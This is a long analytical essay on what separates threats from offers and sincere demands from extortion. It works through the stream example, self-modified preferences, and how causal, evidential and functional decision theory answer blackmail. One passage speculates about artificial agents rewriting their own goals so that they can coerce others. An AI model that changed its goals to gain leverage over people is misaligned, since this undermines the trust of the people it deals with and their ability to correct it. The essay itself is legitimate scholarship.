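A photographer takes pictures of an adulterous couple and offers to sell them the pictures for a large sum. If he took the pictures in order to make this offer, it is ordinary blackmail. Suppose instead that he was photographing a street for a magazine and the couple happened to be standing in it. He can then say that publication is the default, and that he is charging a fee to withhold a picture he would otherwise have used.

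The influence test separates these two photographers. If they knew that the couple would never pay, the magazine photographer would still publish, but the blackmailer would not have taken the pictures. A mixed case is a photographer who works near a hotel known for affairs because it brings in some extra money. Even if his reason for publishing is genuine, he chose that street to have something to sell.

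The case is hardest when nobody is scheming. Suppose photographers choose their streets at random, but only those who happen to work near such hotels earn enough to stay in business. Each may pass the influence test, yet they are all there because couples pay. A single couple would gain nothing by refusing, since the photographer would publish anyway, but if all couples refused, most of these photographers would eventually have to find other work.

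In a pay dispute, each side may sincerely believe in its own default. Suppose workers earn £30 an hour and management wants to pay £27. The union says that decent pay is long-standing company policy, so the default is £30 and management is threatening to take £3 away. Management says that the default is a profitable company, that pay should therefore fall to £27 because the industry is in decline, and that the union is threatening to strike to extract an extra £3. If they begin to converge on £28.50, either side may treat that as the default and accuse the other of extortion for moving away from it.

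Here the influence test at least does not depend on the company's history. If management says it will close a workshop unless the workers accept £27, the test is whether it would close the workshop even if it were certain that they would never accept. It would if the workshop loses money at £30. The company's accounts would show whether it does, but the union may not be able to see or trust them.

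Negotiators also try to move the default in their own favour. One may say that he is happy with the terms but not sure he can control his army if he goes home with nothing. He is presenting an invasion as the default and himself as the man trying to prevent it. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans treated a Cuba without nuclear missiles as the default, while the Soviets took it for granted that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans had done in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing towards the American blockade, the default arguably became nuclear war, and hardly any demand would count as extortion compared with that.

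### Extortion and brinkmanship

Armstrong later looked for the difference in the audience. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, he uses "extortion" for a demand backed by a threat to hurt the target, and "brinkmanship" for a demand backed by a threat to wreck a deal both sides want. Carrying out either threat may hurt the person who made it. He admits that he uses neither word in quite its everyday sense.

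A reputation for carrying out threats helps an extortioner and hurts a trader. Suppose each deals with twenty people. If one of them resists the extortioner, he can make an example of that person to keep the other nineteen paying. He may even hope that somebody will resist. If the trader wrecks one deal because the terms were not generous enough, the other nineteen will offer him fewer and worse deals, or avoid him.

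The advantage disappears when the numbers of extortioners and targets change. If there is one target and many possible extortioners, the target has a strong reason to resist, because giving in would attract others. Armstrong thinks extortion and brinkmanship are essentially the same when there are only two parties and nobody of comparable power is watching, as with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War.

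A commenter doubted that the line was clear even with many targets, citing Walmart's apparent success in insisting on very low prices from its suppliers. Armstrong replied that this is closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible buyer will go out of business if that buyer refuses it. The commenter objected that refusing a supplier does not hurt Walmart as long as it can find another adequate one. The reply was a numerical example. Suppose it costs Walmart $1 to check a supplier, and no supplier will go below $10. Walmart checks one that asks $10.50 and publicly refuses. It must now spend at least $11 to check and buy from another, so it has lost at least 50 cents in order to look tough.

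The difference seems to be whether the target can avoid the demander altogether. People can stop trading with a difficult merchant and be no worse off than if they had never met him, but the extortioner's neighbour cannot move his fields to another stream. The distinction therefore helps predict who will carry out a threat, but it still depends on what the target would have without the demander.

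### A threat to pay somebody

*Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extortioner who threatens to give money away. He demands a fee from one player in a game and makes a binding promise that, if this target refuses, he will pay a certain player a bonus for making a certain move. If the target pays, the game goes on as before, except that the target is poorer by the fee. If the target refuses, the bonus changes what the players want to do, and the target ends up worse off.

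To avoid ambiguity, the paper assumes that the original game has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one combination of definite moves that neither player would want to depart from alone. The bonus must be large enough to make the new move part of an equilibrium and to eliminate the old one. The fee must be less than the target would lose from the change.

Suppose the upstream owner has no use for the stream's water, would lose 5 by diverting it, and is threatening nobody. A stranger tells the downstream owner, "Pay me 12, or I'll give your neighbour 6 if he diverts the stream." The upstream owner would divert it for any bonus above 5, and the downstream owner would then lose 20. The downstream owner should therefore accept any fee below 20, so he pays the 12, and the stranger never has to hand over the 6.

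The person who gets the bonus can even be the victim. Suppose a shopkeeper earns 10 at his usual prices and would lose 1 by cutting them, whatever his rival did. His rival always matches his prices, and a cut by the rival would cost him another 6. If somebody promises him a bonus of 2 for cutting his prices, he gains from the cut whatever the rival does. The rival then cuts too, and the shopkeeper ends up with 5, including the bonus, so he would pay any fee below 5 to prevent the promise.

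Ramírez and colleagues call the scheme non-coercive because it uses a reward instead of a punishment. They also say that the commitment functions as a threat when it leaves the target worse off, and that the extortioner has no rational incentive to pay the bonus after a refusal. Those two features are enough to make it a threat by Schelling's definition. The case of the stranger at the stream also meets all four conditions of the decision tree. The stranger gets 12 if the target surrenders, 0 by default or by backing down, and −6 if he carries out the threat, while the target gets −12, 0 and −20 in the same three cases. It is also a threat on Steiner's baseline, because the water would have kept flowing if the stranger had said nothing.

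The moral baseline is less clear, since the upstream owner may be entitled to divert his water and the stranger may be entitled to pay him to do so. The stranger may also sincerely prefer to pay. If he sold water by the cart and expected to earn 9 from the downstream owner once that owner's fields were dry, he would want to pay the 6 after a refusal, and his announcement would be a warning.

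## What if the demander has changed its own preferences?

Suppose the extortioner changes his tastes instead of using the contract. Over a winter he trains himself to love the sight of water running through his ditches, until diverting the stream gives him 9 units of pleasure. Diverting still costs him 5, so he now gains 4 overall, as the farmer does. In spring he asks his neighbour for 12.

A self-modified preference is one that an agent gave itself, in this case so that it would want to carry out a threat. Judged only by his present preferences, the extortioner gets the same result as the farmer on every test. After a refusal he prefers to divert the stream, and he would do so even if certain that nobody would ever pay him. He would also do it if his neighbour had a well, because he enjoys the water and doesn't care about the dry fields. A neighbour who refuses him is left with −20. Somebody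 who knew only the two men's present preferences would have to call both demands sincere.

He now also has the farmer's trouble with promises, because he would gain another 4 by diverting the stream even after he had been paid. A taste for diverting it would serve him better if he felt it only after a refusal. He would then get 12 by leaving the stream alone after a payment and only 7 by diverting it. We would ordinarily call such a taste vengefulness, and it has to be worth just over 5 to him, the same as the penalty in his contract.

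### The winter before the demand

The extortioner differs from the farmer in how he acquired his preference. The origin test is whether the demander would have changed his preference even if he had been sure that the target would never respond to the change. This applies the influence test to an earlier choice, and it too has to cover everyone he hopes to influence.

We have to work out the answer from his original preferences, since those were the only ones he had when he decided. By those preferences, water in his ditches is worth nothing and diverting it leaves him 5 worse off. The table uses them to score his options, assuming he picks the vengeful version of the taste.

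| | Neighbour pays if he expects diversion | Neighbour never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner keeps his old tastes | 0 | 0 |
| Extortioner makes himself vengeful | 12 | −5 |

If he knows that his neighbour never pays, changing his tastes would only make him divert the stream at a loss, so he leaves them alone and his demand is a threat. If he is unsure whether his neighbour will pay, changing his tastes is a gamble. He gains 12 if the neighbour pays and loses 5 if the neighbour refuses, so the gamble is worth taking unless he thinks the chance of refusal is above 12 in 17, or about 71%.

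One commenter suggested asking what a demander would do if he thought the target could not respond to incentives. The commenter noticed that this seemed to give everyone a reason to turn himself into a sadist, so that his threats would look like offers. The commenter also replied to this problem by pointing out that the target can assume nobody would have turned himself into a sadist without expecting the target to respond.

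The same answer works if the extortioner changed his preferences at an earlier step. He might first make himself someone who likes acquiring new tastes, then claim that he would have acquired this one anyway. The target can ask why he made himself that way.

People also change their tastes for reasons that have nothing to do with their neighbours. If the same man had taken up water gardening to please his wife, he would have done it even if his neighbour never paid anyone, and his preference would be as sincere as the farmer's. If he did it partly to please her and partly for the 12, he passes the test as long as pleasing her would have been reason enough on its own.

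### Keltham leaves his pain alone

In *Planecrash*, Keltham expects the goddess Pharasma to look into this kind of history. He means to destroy Creation if he has to, even though the thought hurts him badly, so he has a reason to make himself hurt less. He doesn't do so because, as he thinks in *the meeting of their minds*, Pharasma might see the change as self-modification planned to extort her.

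He can imagine two ways she would be right. The original Keltham might have flinched at the last moment, so that dulling the pain would create a willingness to destroy Creation that he didn't have before. He might also have believed, deep down, that Pharasma would give in to the altered Keltham and nobody would have to destroy Creation. In the second case he would be doing what the extortioner did over the winter. Keltham doesn't think this is mostly what was going on, but he knows his motives are muddled and that Pharasma might find some of it in them. So he leaves the feelings in place, where they can affect his final decision.

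This caution is hard on a sincere man. Magic later makes him wise enough to stop the pain by not thinking the painful thoughts in the form that triggers it, but he plans to think them in that form again before the end. He could also rebuild himself as a healthier person, but he hardly dares to, because the result might be too different from the man who first decided, and from that man's reasons.

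The story also gives an argument that a coherent agent, meaning one whose choices all serve a single consistent set of preferences, would almost never do what the extortioner did. Someone who makes himself more willing to do something will do it in more circumstances, including some where it goes against his present preferences. Those circumstances might arise, so the change carries an expected loss by his present preferences. For the extortioner, this loss is the chance of a refusal multiplied by 5. There seems to be nothing to gain from the change, because a coherent agent that would benefit from predictably doing something can predictably do it without changing its preferences. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, which is about targets who change themselves, also warns that changing one's goals is usually a disadvantage.

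The claim that a demander gains nothing by changing its own preferences holds for someone who can settle on a policy and be believed, but it is weak for ordinary people. Everybody along the stream knows that if they refuse, the extortioner with his original preferences will stay at home, because diverting the stream is worth −5 to him and staying at home is worth 0. He therefore stands to gain 12 by changing his preferences. A coherent extortioner could simply resolve to divert the stream, so he would not need to change them. But because he would still have his old preferences, his demand would be a threat by Schelling's definition, and nobody would need to examine his past to establish that.

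### Objections to judging by origins

Every preference has a cause. The farmer wants crops because he gets hungry, and a quarrel made the spiteful neighbour spiteful. If having a cause disqualified a preference, nobody would be sincere. The origin test disqualifies only a preference that the demander would lack if he had expected no response to it. The farmer's preference passes because he would get hungry whoever his neighbour was.

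Inborn vengefulness is a harder case. Suppose a man was born with a temper that makes him divert the stream whenever somebody refuses him. He never chose the temper and has no plan to profit from it, but he may have inherited it because his ancestors' neighbours gave way to angry people. Refusing him today can't change what happened to his ancestors. If everyone refused angry people for many generations, such tempers might become rarer, but a single neighbour who refuses would lose 20 and gain nothing. The neighbour has a reason to care where a preference came from only if his own policy, or that of people like him, could have affected whether it arose.

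A target may also be unable to find out where a preference came from. The extortioner doesn't have to mention that he changed his preferences over the winter, and by spring he describes them truthfully. Suppose that half of all upstream owners are farmers and the other half are extortioners who could change themselves. A target who pays everybody loses 12 each time. If everyone knows that he pays nobody, he loses 20 to each farmer and nothing to the extortioners, who don't bother to change, so his average loss is 10. If he could see origins, and everyone knew he paid only farmers, his average loss would be 6. He therefore loses an average of 4 more because he can't see origins, but he can still use the origin test to choose a policy, because he needs only a rough idea of how common farmers are.

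The most serious objection is that once the extortioner has changed his preferences, how he came to have them makes no difference to the target's options. The target loses 12 by paying and 20 by refusing, just as with the farmer. As with the contract, a policy of refusing helps only if the extortioner learns of it before he binds himself.

Keltham argues elsewhere in the story that if someone threatens to break your arm unless you hand over your shoes, you should fight back, even though a broken arm is worse than losing your shoes. A commenter on Kwa (2022), *The case for turning glowfic into Sequences*, thinks Keltham is relying on the conditions of his home world, where experts have worked hard to create a society in which his advice holds. In the commenter's view, he hasn't grasped how the game changes in Creation.

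Refusing an extortioner who has changed his own preferences doesn't teach him much, either. The man who signed a contract regrets it after a refusal because he is 5 worse off, but the man who changed his tastes enjoys watching his ditches fill and is 4 better off by his own reckoning. Other owners who still have ordinary tastes can learn from the refusal, because they see that he went to great trouble, spent 5 and was never paid.

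### Hired managers and inherited tempers

Economists have studied two other ways to benefit from a useful preference: hiring somebody who has it and being born with it. Hiring somebody for this purpose is called strategic delegation. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd found that owners who want only profit will almost never tell their managers to maximize it. If the firms compete by deciding how much to produce, each owner does better by rewarding his manager for sales as well as profit. The manager then produces more, and a rival who knows how the manager is paid produces less. When both owners do this, both firms produce more and earn less than if neither had.

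The rival has to know about the manager's pay and believe that it won't change. Suppose the extortioner hires a steward and promises him a bonus of 4 for diverting the stream after a refusal. Diverting it would still cost the extortioner 5, so a refusal would cost him 9 in total. Once the neighbour refused, the extortioner would rather pay the steward 5 to do nothing, and the steward would rather take the 5 than the 4. If the neighbour expects them to make this deal, he refuses. A man who has changed his own tastes doesn't have this weakness, because he looks forward to diverting the stream and doesn't want to change back.

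Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) introduced the indirect evolutionary approach to studying inherited preferences. In this approach, people's preferences determine their actions, their actions determine their material success, and that success determines which preferences spread. A preference can therefore spread even if acting on it harms its owner materially, provided that other people treat him better because he has it.

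Suppose that a few upstream owners are born vengeful and the rest are ordinary extortioners. If neighbours can recognize the vengeful ones, they pay them 12 and pay the others nothing, so vengefulness spreads. If neighbours can't tell them apart, they refuse everyone, each vengeful owner loses 5, and vengefulness dies out. Suppose next that a neighbour recognizes a vengeful owner with probability *q*, and pays only if he does. The vengeful owner's average material payoff is

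12*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 17*q* − 5,

which is above the ordinary owner's 0 if *q* is more than 5/17, or about 29%. If neighbours never paid anyone, the vengeful owner would get −5 however easy he was to recognize.

Distorted preferences can also be an advantage in games without threats. Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel, in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), found that in almost every game a player benefits from some distortion of his real payoffs, because of how it affects the other players. Evolution will therefore not settle on people who simply maximize those payoffs. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed that a stable outcome must be efficient if people can observe one another's preferences. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the game scored in real payoffs, so the distortions no longer benefit anyone.

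An artificial agent that could rewrite its own goals and let others inspect them might be recognized as having those goals more easily than a person would. Under fierce competition, many such agents might even end up with nearly the same goals, the ones best for influencing others.

People rely largely on their emotions to make threats and promises credible. Jack Hirshleifer (1987) described emotions as guarantors of both. An angry man retaliates even when he would gain more by stopping, so other people take care not to anger him. Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that such emotions can benefit the people who have them because others can partly recognize who those people are, for instance by face or voice.

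Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, apply Frank's idea to people who reject low offers. A player who rejects an offer gets nothing, so it is puzzling that evolution has left so many people willing to do it. They argue that although rejecting an offer always forfeits money, being known as someone who would reject a low one brings better offers.

In Akdeniz and van Veelen's simulation, each individual inherits three numbers: the smallest share he will accept, the offer he makes when he knows nothing about the other player, and the most he will offer to satisfy a player whose minimum he knows. They then vary the chance that proposers know the other player's minimum. If proposers never know it, a high minimum only loses a player money, and minimums stay low. As the chance rises, people with high minimums get better offers and the average minimum goes up. Offers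 to strangers also go up, because a proposer who doesn't know whom he is facing has to allow for a rejection. Even occasional, imperfect recognition can have this effect.

In the simulation, the chance of recognition is fixed, but people would try to change it. Those with high minimums want proposers to know their minimums, while those with low minimums would like to hide them.

Experiments with real players give the theory some support. If people rejected offers only by mistake, the most common minimum should be zero, and higher minimums should be steadily rarer. But Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled several experiments and found that fewer people had a minimum below a quarter of the money than had one between a quarter and a half. They conclude that rejecting offers must bring some evolutionary benefit. The benefit need not come from commitment, but they also point out that rejection rates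 depend on whether a person or a computer made the offer. This fits commitment well, because a reputation for rejecting unfair offers can influence only somebody who chooses what to offer.

If this account is right, people who reject low offers fail the origin test, because the trait spread only through its effect on proposers. A proposer who meets one of them today should still take the preference at face value, because that person will reject a low offer and the proposer will get nothing.

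### Pretending to be sincere

Faking a preference is much easier than acquiring one. Suppose another extortioner falsely tells his neighbour that he loves running water. If the neighbour refuses, the extortioner still gets −5 from carrying out his threat and 0 from leaving the stream alone, so he leaves it alone.

| Upstream owner | Target's payoff if the refusal is a surprise | Target's payoff if the owner knew of the policy from the start |
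|---|---|---|
| Farmer | −20 | −20 |
| Extortioner who changed his tastes | −20 | 0 |
| Extortioner who only pretends | 0 | 0 |

The neighbour can safely refuse the pretender at any time, but he can safely refuse the man who might change his tastes only if that man learns of the policy before changing them. A spell like the one Keltham and Carissa use would expose the pretender at once, because he is lying about his feelings. The man who has changed his tastes is describing his feelings truthfully, so a mind-reader would have to search his memories of the winter for evidence of the change.

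Readers of *Planecrash* used an example to argue about pretence, in which robbers tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the robbers could get what they want by killing the farmers and taking the wheat, killing is their best alternative to an agreement. As one reader understood Yudkowsky's view, the demand is then not a threat, and the farmers should give up the wheat. If the robbers are not willing to kill, they are bluffing, and the farmers should refuse.

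The same reader thought this might not be crazy and compared it to the lavish hospitality of the ancient Greeks. That hospitality could make sense if something else limited how many armed strangers came to the door. Another reader doubted the comparison because stories usually show guest-friendship between nobles, who could presumably have driven bandits off.

A critic complained that exempting sincere demands rewards pretence. If farmers give in only to robbers who would really kill them, every robber has a reason to act like a killer. The farmers then have to judge each time whether a robber is bluffing, which is much more complicated than following a rule against giving in to threats.

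The critic is right about the incentive, as the stream example shows. If the neighbour thinks there is a probability *p* that the man upstream would really divert the water, refusing costs him 20*p* on average and paying costs him 12, so he should pay if *p* is above 60%. But anyone can claim to be a farmer, so every pretender will, and the neighbour learns nothing from the claim. He has to go by how common farmers are among the men making the demand. If seven in ten are farmers, he pays them all, including the pretenders. If only five in ten are, he refuses them all, and every real farmer diverts the stream and loses a sale that would have left him 8 better off.

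A farmer can't escape this just by spending money to prove that he is serious. Being believed is worth 8 to him, because he would otherwise divert the stream and get 4. It is worth 12 to a pretender, who would otherwise get nothing, so the pretender can afford to outspend him. The farmer needs evidence that is cheap for him and expensive for a pretender. This might be ploughed fields and a barn full of seed, which he wanted anyway. A pretender would have to plough the fields and buy the seed only for show, and would give up if that cost him more than 12.

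The farmers facing the robbers could avoid the problem of pretence by refusing everyone who says "do this or else", since no show of ruthlessness would then get a robber any wheat. This would work against bluffers and discourage gangs from making their demands believable by recruiting men who enjoy killing, as Schelling's extortioners do. Robbers who consider the wheat worth a massacre would still come, and the farmers would need walls or guards to stop them.

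## Why might refusing threats be the best policy?

An extortioner makes a threat because he expects it to work, so he has no reason to threaten a neighbour who is known to refuse. The neighbour gets this benefit only if he really would refuse, even when an extortioner has already signed a contract and refusing would leave the neighbour 8 worse off than paying. Refusing can still be his best policy, because it deters most such threats.

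### How often a threat has to work

Let *g* be what the demander gains if the target yields, *c* what it costs him to carry out the threat, and *q* the chance that the target yields. Suppose that the demander has to carry out the threat after a refusal, as the extortioner does once he has signed. On average, threatening gets him

*qg* − (1 − *q*)*c*.

He gets 0 if he makes no threat, so a threat is worth making only if *q* is above *c*/(*g* + *c*). In the stream example, *g* is 12 and *c* is 5, so the threat is worthwhile if the chance of yielding is above 5/17, or about 29%. The same fraction was the threshold for vengefulness to spread among upstream owners, since a vengeful owner takes the same gamble.

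A target can therefore deter this extortioner without being certain to refuse. If the target refuses three times in four, a threat earns the extortioner 3 on average from payments and costs him 3.75 on average from diversions. Threats that cost little to carry out are much harder to deter. If diverting the stream cost only 0.5, the threat would be profitable as long as more than one target in 25 gave in.

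The extortioner often can't tell the neighbours apart, and then *q* is the proportion of them who would pay. Suppose that 40 out of 100 would. Threatening all of them earns him an average of 1.8 per neighbour, so he does it, and the 60 who refuse lose 20 each. If one more neighbour resolved to refuse, he would still threaten everyone. It would take 11 more to make the threats unprofitable. A lone refuser therefore benefits from his policy only if the extortioner can recognize him.

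### When some demanders go ahead anyway

Some demanders would carry out the harm even against a target with a firm policy of refusing. Let *s* be their share of all demanders. Some of them are farmers or spiteful neighbours. Others signed their contracts before they heard about the policy, or heard about it and didn't believe it.

Let *L* be what the harm costs the target. If he always yields, every demander costs him *g*, because the money he hands over is the money the demander gains. If he always refuses, a share *s* of the demanders cost him *L* each and the others leave him alone, so his average loss is *sL*. Always refusing beats always yielding when

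*sL* < *g*.

In the stream example, *L* is 20 and *g* is 12, so refusing is better as long as *s* is below 0.6.

Suppose the target meets a hundred upstream owners over the years, and thirty of them would go ahead regardless. Always paying costs him 1,200, and always refusing costs him 600. He may well regret those thirty refusals, since he could have bought off the same thirty men for 360. But once people learned that he paid, the other seventy would turn up too and take another 840. (If he can recognize some of the thirty as farmers, he should of course buy their water.)

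The limit on *s* falls as the harm grows. If the target would lose 1,200 instead of 20 without the water, refusing would be better only if fewer than one demander in a hundred went ahead. Refusing is therefore hardest when the demand is small and the threatened harm is large.

These results depend on several assumptions. As before, demanders have to learn the target's policy before they bind themselves, and respond to what they learn. (Field evidence is needed to tell whether kidnappers or hackers do.) The calculation also assumes that yielding costs the target exactly *g*. If he had to sell a field at a bad price to raise the 12, so that yielding cost him 15, refusing would be better up to an *s* of 0.75. Finally, it assumes that the same number of demanders would turn up under either policy. A reputation for paying probably attracts more of them, which strengthens the case for refusing.

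The target must also be able to stick to the policy when refusing would harm him. Suppose an extortioner misjudges him and signs the contract. If a rational person would pay at that point, an extortioner who expects the target to be rational will sign, and the policy deters nobody. Whether a rational target can have a refusal policy therefore seems to depend on what it is rational to do after the threat.

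### What the target should do on rival decision theories

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects, treating everything the act can't affect as fixed. The extortioner has already signed the contract and the target can't undo that, so the target should pay. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes causal decision theory as the most commonly accepted decision theory in contemporary philosophy. Its main rival has been evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The target already knows that the demand has come, so news that he will pay would be better than news that he will refuse. He should therefore pay under this theory too.

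A causal decision theorist can still see in advance the value of a policy of refusing. Before the extortioner signs, the theorist would give as much as 12 for a device that forced him to refuse. Once the demand had arrived, he would give as much as 8 to get rid of the device. Arbital describes the same reversal in another puzzle and counts it as a flaw in causal decision theory, because the agent pays to restrict his choices and then pays again to remove the restriction.

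Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a theory on which the target of a threat refuses without any commitment device. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure that turns a situation into a choice, and other things can depend on the same procedure. For example, two working calculators will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither causes the other's answer, but it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other stayed the same. Somebody who predicts you accurately has a model of how you decide, which is something like a second calculator. On functional decision theory, you should therefore ask what would follow if your procedure gave a different answer wherever it runs, including in the predictor's model.

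Their main example of a threat is mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it within 24 hours unless the victim wires her $1,000, and she can't stop the program once it is running. With $1,000 to gain and $1,000,000 to lose, she profits on average only if the chance that the victim yields is above about 99.9%. But she can predict the victim's choice perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

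Under causal and evidential decision theory, a victim who gets the letter pays, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresaw this and so knew it was safe to start the program. Under functional decision theory, the victim compares the hypothetical world where her decision procedure answers "pay" with the one where it answers "refuse". In the first, the blackmailer predicts that she will pay and starts the program, and the victim loses $1,000. In the second, the blackmailer predicts that she will refuse, no letter comes, and the victim loses nothing. She therefore refuses, even if she has already received a letter.

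Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the victim should refuse, even after the letter has come and she can work out that she is one of the unlucky 0.09%. She should pay if the error rate is above 0.1%, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. This is the condition *sL* < *g* again, with the blackmailer's error rate as *s*. (The paper's example of a higher rate is 0.011%, which must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

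Updateless decision theory supports the same conclusion with a simpler argument. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to the probabilities it had before observing anything, then follows that policy in whatever situation it faces. At the stream, such a target would have calculated that he loses 20*s* on average if his policy is to refuse and 12 if it is to pay. If *s* is 0.3, he refuses, even when the extortioner shows him a signed contract. Arbital also treats functional decision theory as updateless, because its formula selects policies rather than single acts.

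One case separates the evidential theory from the other two. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether it is true, and writes to say that either there are no termites and you are going to pay him $1,000, or there are termites and you are not going to pay. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be proof that the house is sound. But the letter has no effect on whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is *p*, someone who would pay loses $1,000,000 × *p* plus $1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, while someone who would refuse loses only the $1,000,000 × *p*. The predictor gets the money without threatening to do anything, because he has made paying him a sign of good news.

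| Demand | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer asks for 12 | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Mechanical blackmail, accurate predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |

The functional decision theorist pays the farmer because the farmer will divert the water whatever he predicts about his neighbour.

### Is it too late to refuse?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks refusing in such cases is insane. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are sure that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing would teach nobody anything. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes, because you have already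 received the demand, even though a person who refuses would probably never have received it.

The case is less damaging than it looks, because a functional decision theorist would usually pay too. If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, she refuses only if the blackmailer mistakes fewer than one in a million refusers for payers, and no real blackmailer is that accurate. But Schwarz can stipulate one who is, and then the disagreement returns. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept.

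One reader replied that people who refuse to pay would never be blackmailed if the predictor were perfect, and that with an imperfect predictor they would be blackmailed so rarely that they would still do better overall. Schwarz agrees that selfish people who follow functional decision theory often do better on average. He thinks a fairer test is to put people into many different decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about, and see who does best in them. By that test, people already facing a blackmailer do best if they pay.

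Another reader suggested that you can't be sure you are really being threatened. You might be a version of yourself that the blackmailer is imagining while he decides whether to go ahead, in which case your refusal stops the real threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. The suggestion also works only if the imaginary person cares what happens to the real one, and a strictly selfish person would not.

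Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory does best in "fair" problems, where the result depends on what people do and not on how they decide. Someone who set out to punish the theory's followers could make them worse off than everybody else, but he could do the same to followers of any theory. The blackmail case is fair in this sense because the blackmailer cares only whether her victim will pay. Schwarz objects that this idea of fairness suits their theory. A causal decision theorist can say that the blackmail case isn't fair, since the result depends partly on a program that is already running and that the victim didn't start. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

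Schwarz also describes a case in which functional decision theory seems to make people's lives worse. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If following it meant not having children, you might not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if you follow the theory, you have children and are miserable, while a causal decision theorist in your place stays childless and happy.

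His own way to resist blackmail is to change what people care about. A causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. In the stream example, the target would have to value his pride at more than 8, the difference between losing 20 and losing 12. He would be changing his own preferences to resist extortion, just as the extortioner trained himself to enjoy diverting water in order to practise it. This solution is closer to how people behave, but it assumes that the target can acquire the pride in time and that he won't feel it towards the farmer.

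### The bomb in the box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case in which there is nobody left to deter. You are the last person in the universe, and you have to take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs you $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to see which box you would choose. She put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and she left a note explaining that she had done so. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases.

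According to functional decision theory, you should take the box with the bomb. People who would do so almost always find the box empty and save $100, just as people who would refuse blackmail almost never receive a letter. MacAskill thinks this violates the very basic principle that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that taking the left-hand box is by far the best policy, given the story's probabilities. Someone who complains about the policy after seeing the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at very good odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. The arithmetic supports Demski unless burning to death is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

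MacAskill doubts that an agent should judge by old probabilities. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then you tasted both and preferred hummus. If you judged by your old probabilities, you would still order avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that policies can respond to what you learn. "Order whichever you turn out to like" does better than "always order avocado", even by the old probabilities. An updateless agent uses new information whenever a policy of using it does better, which is nearly always. The exceptions arise when somebody has predicted how the agent would use the information.

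The remaining argument, the comparison with a gambler, isn't quite enough. A gambler who has lost can't take back his stake, but the person looking at the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski has shown that there is a consistent standard by which taking the bomb is right. MacAskill can accept this and still ask why someone who can see the bomb should follow that standard.

Another of MacAskill's objections matters more for ordinary threats, because few extortioners simulate anyone. A predictor might know only whether you are Scottish or English, and that Scottish and English people tend to choose differently. She isn't running your decision procedure, so functional decision theory would apparently treat her success as a mere correlation. Similarly, an extortioner might threaten everyone in a valley because people there usually pay, without modelling any particular neighbour. By this reasoning,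 a neighbour who follows functional decision theory should pay him. Demski thinks that may sometimes be the right answer. He adds that some of your compatriots may decide for the same reasons as you, so their choices would change along with yours, but he grants that this connection is weak.

It is also unclear what it means to suppose that a fixed procedure gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. Schwarz points out that this is like supposing a mathematical falsehood, from which anything follows by the usual rules. Demski calls the difficulty grave, though he thinks other decision theories will eventually run into it too.

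MacAskill would rather judge acts and people separately. In his view, being the kind of person who refuses blackmailers can be best, because they will leave you alone, but refusing one who has already threatened you can still be a mistake. The refusal would be an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. Demski objects that this leaves causal decision theorists wishing they followed a different theory, whereas followers of functional decision theory are content with their own.

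### Gauthier, Parfit and the coconut

Philosophers debated acts and dispositions long before functional decision theory, which Schwarz notes closely resembles David Gauthier's work. Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so he would gain nothing by returning the help once he had received it. His neighbour knows this and won't help, so both harvest alone.

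Gauthier thinks that this farmer has misunderstood his reasons. The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, and for that he needs to give a sincere assurance that he will return the help. He can't give one if he already believes that he will have sufficient reason to break his word. He should therefore choose between whole courses of action, and the best one available is to give the assurance and keep it. His reason for helping in the second week is that helping is part of this course.

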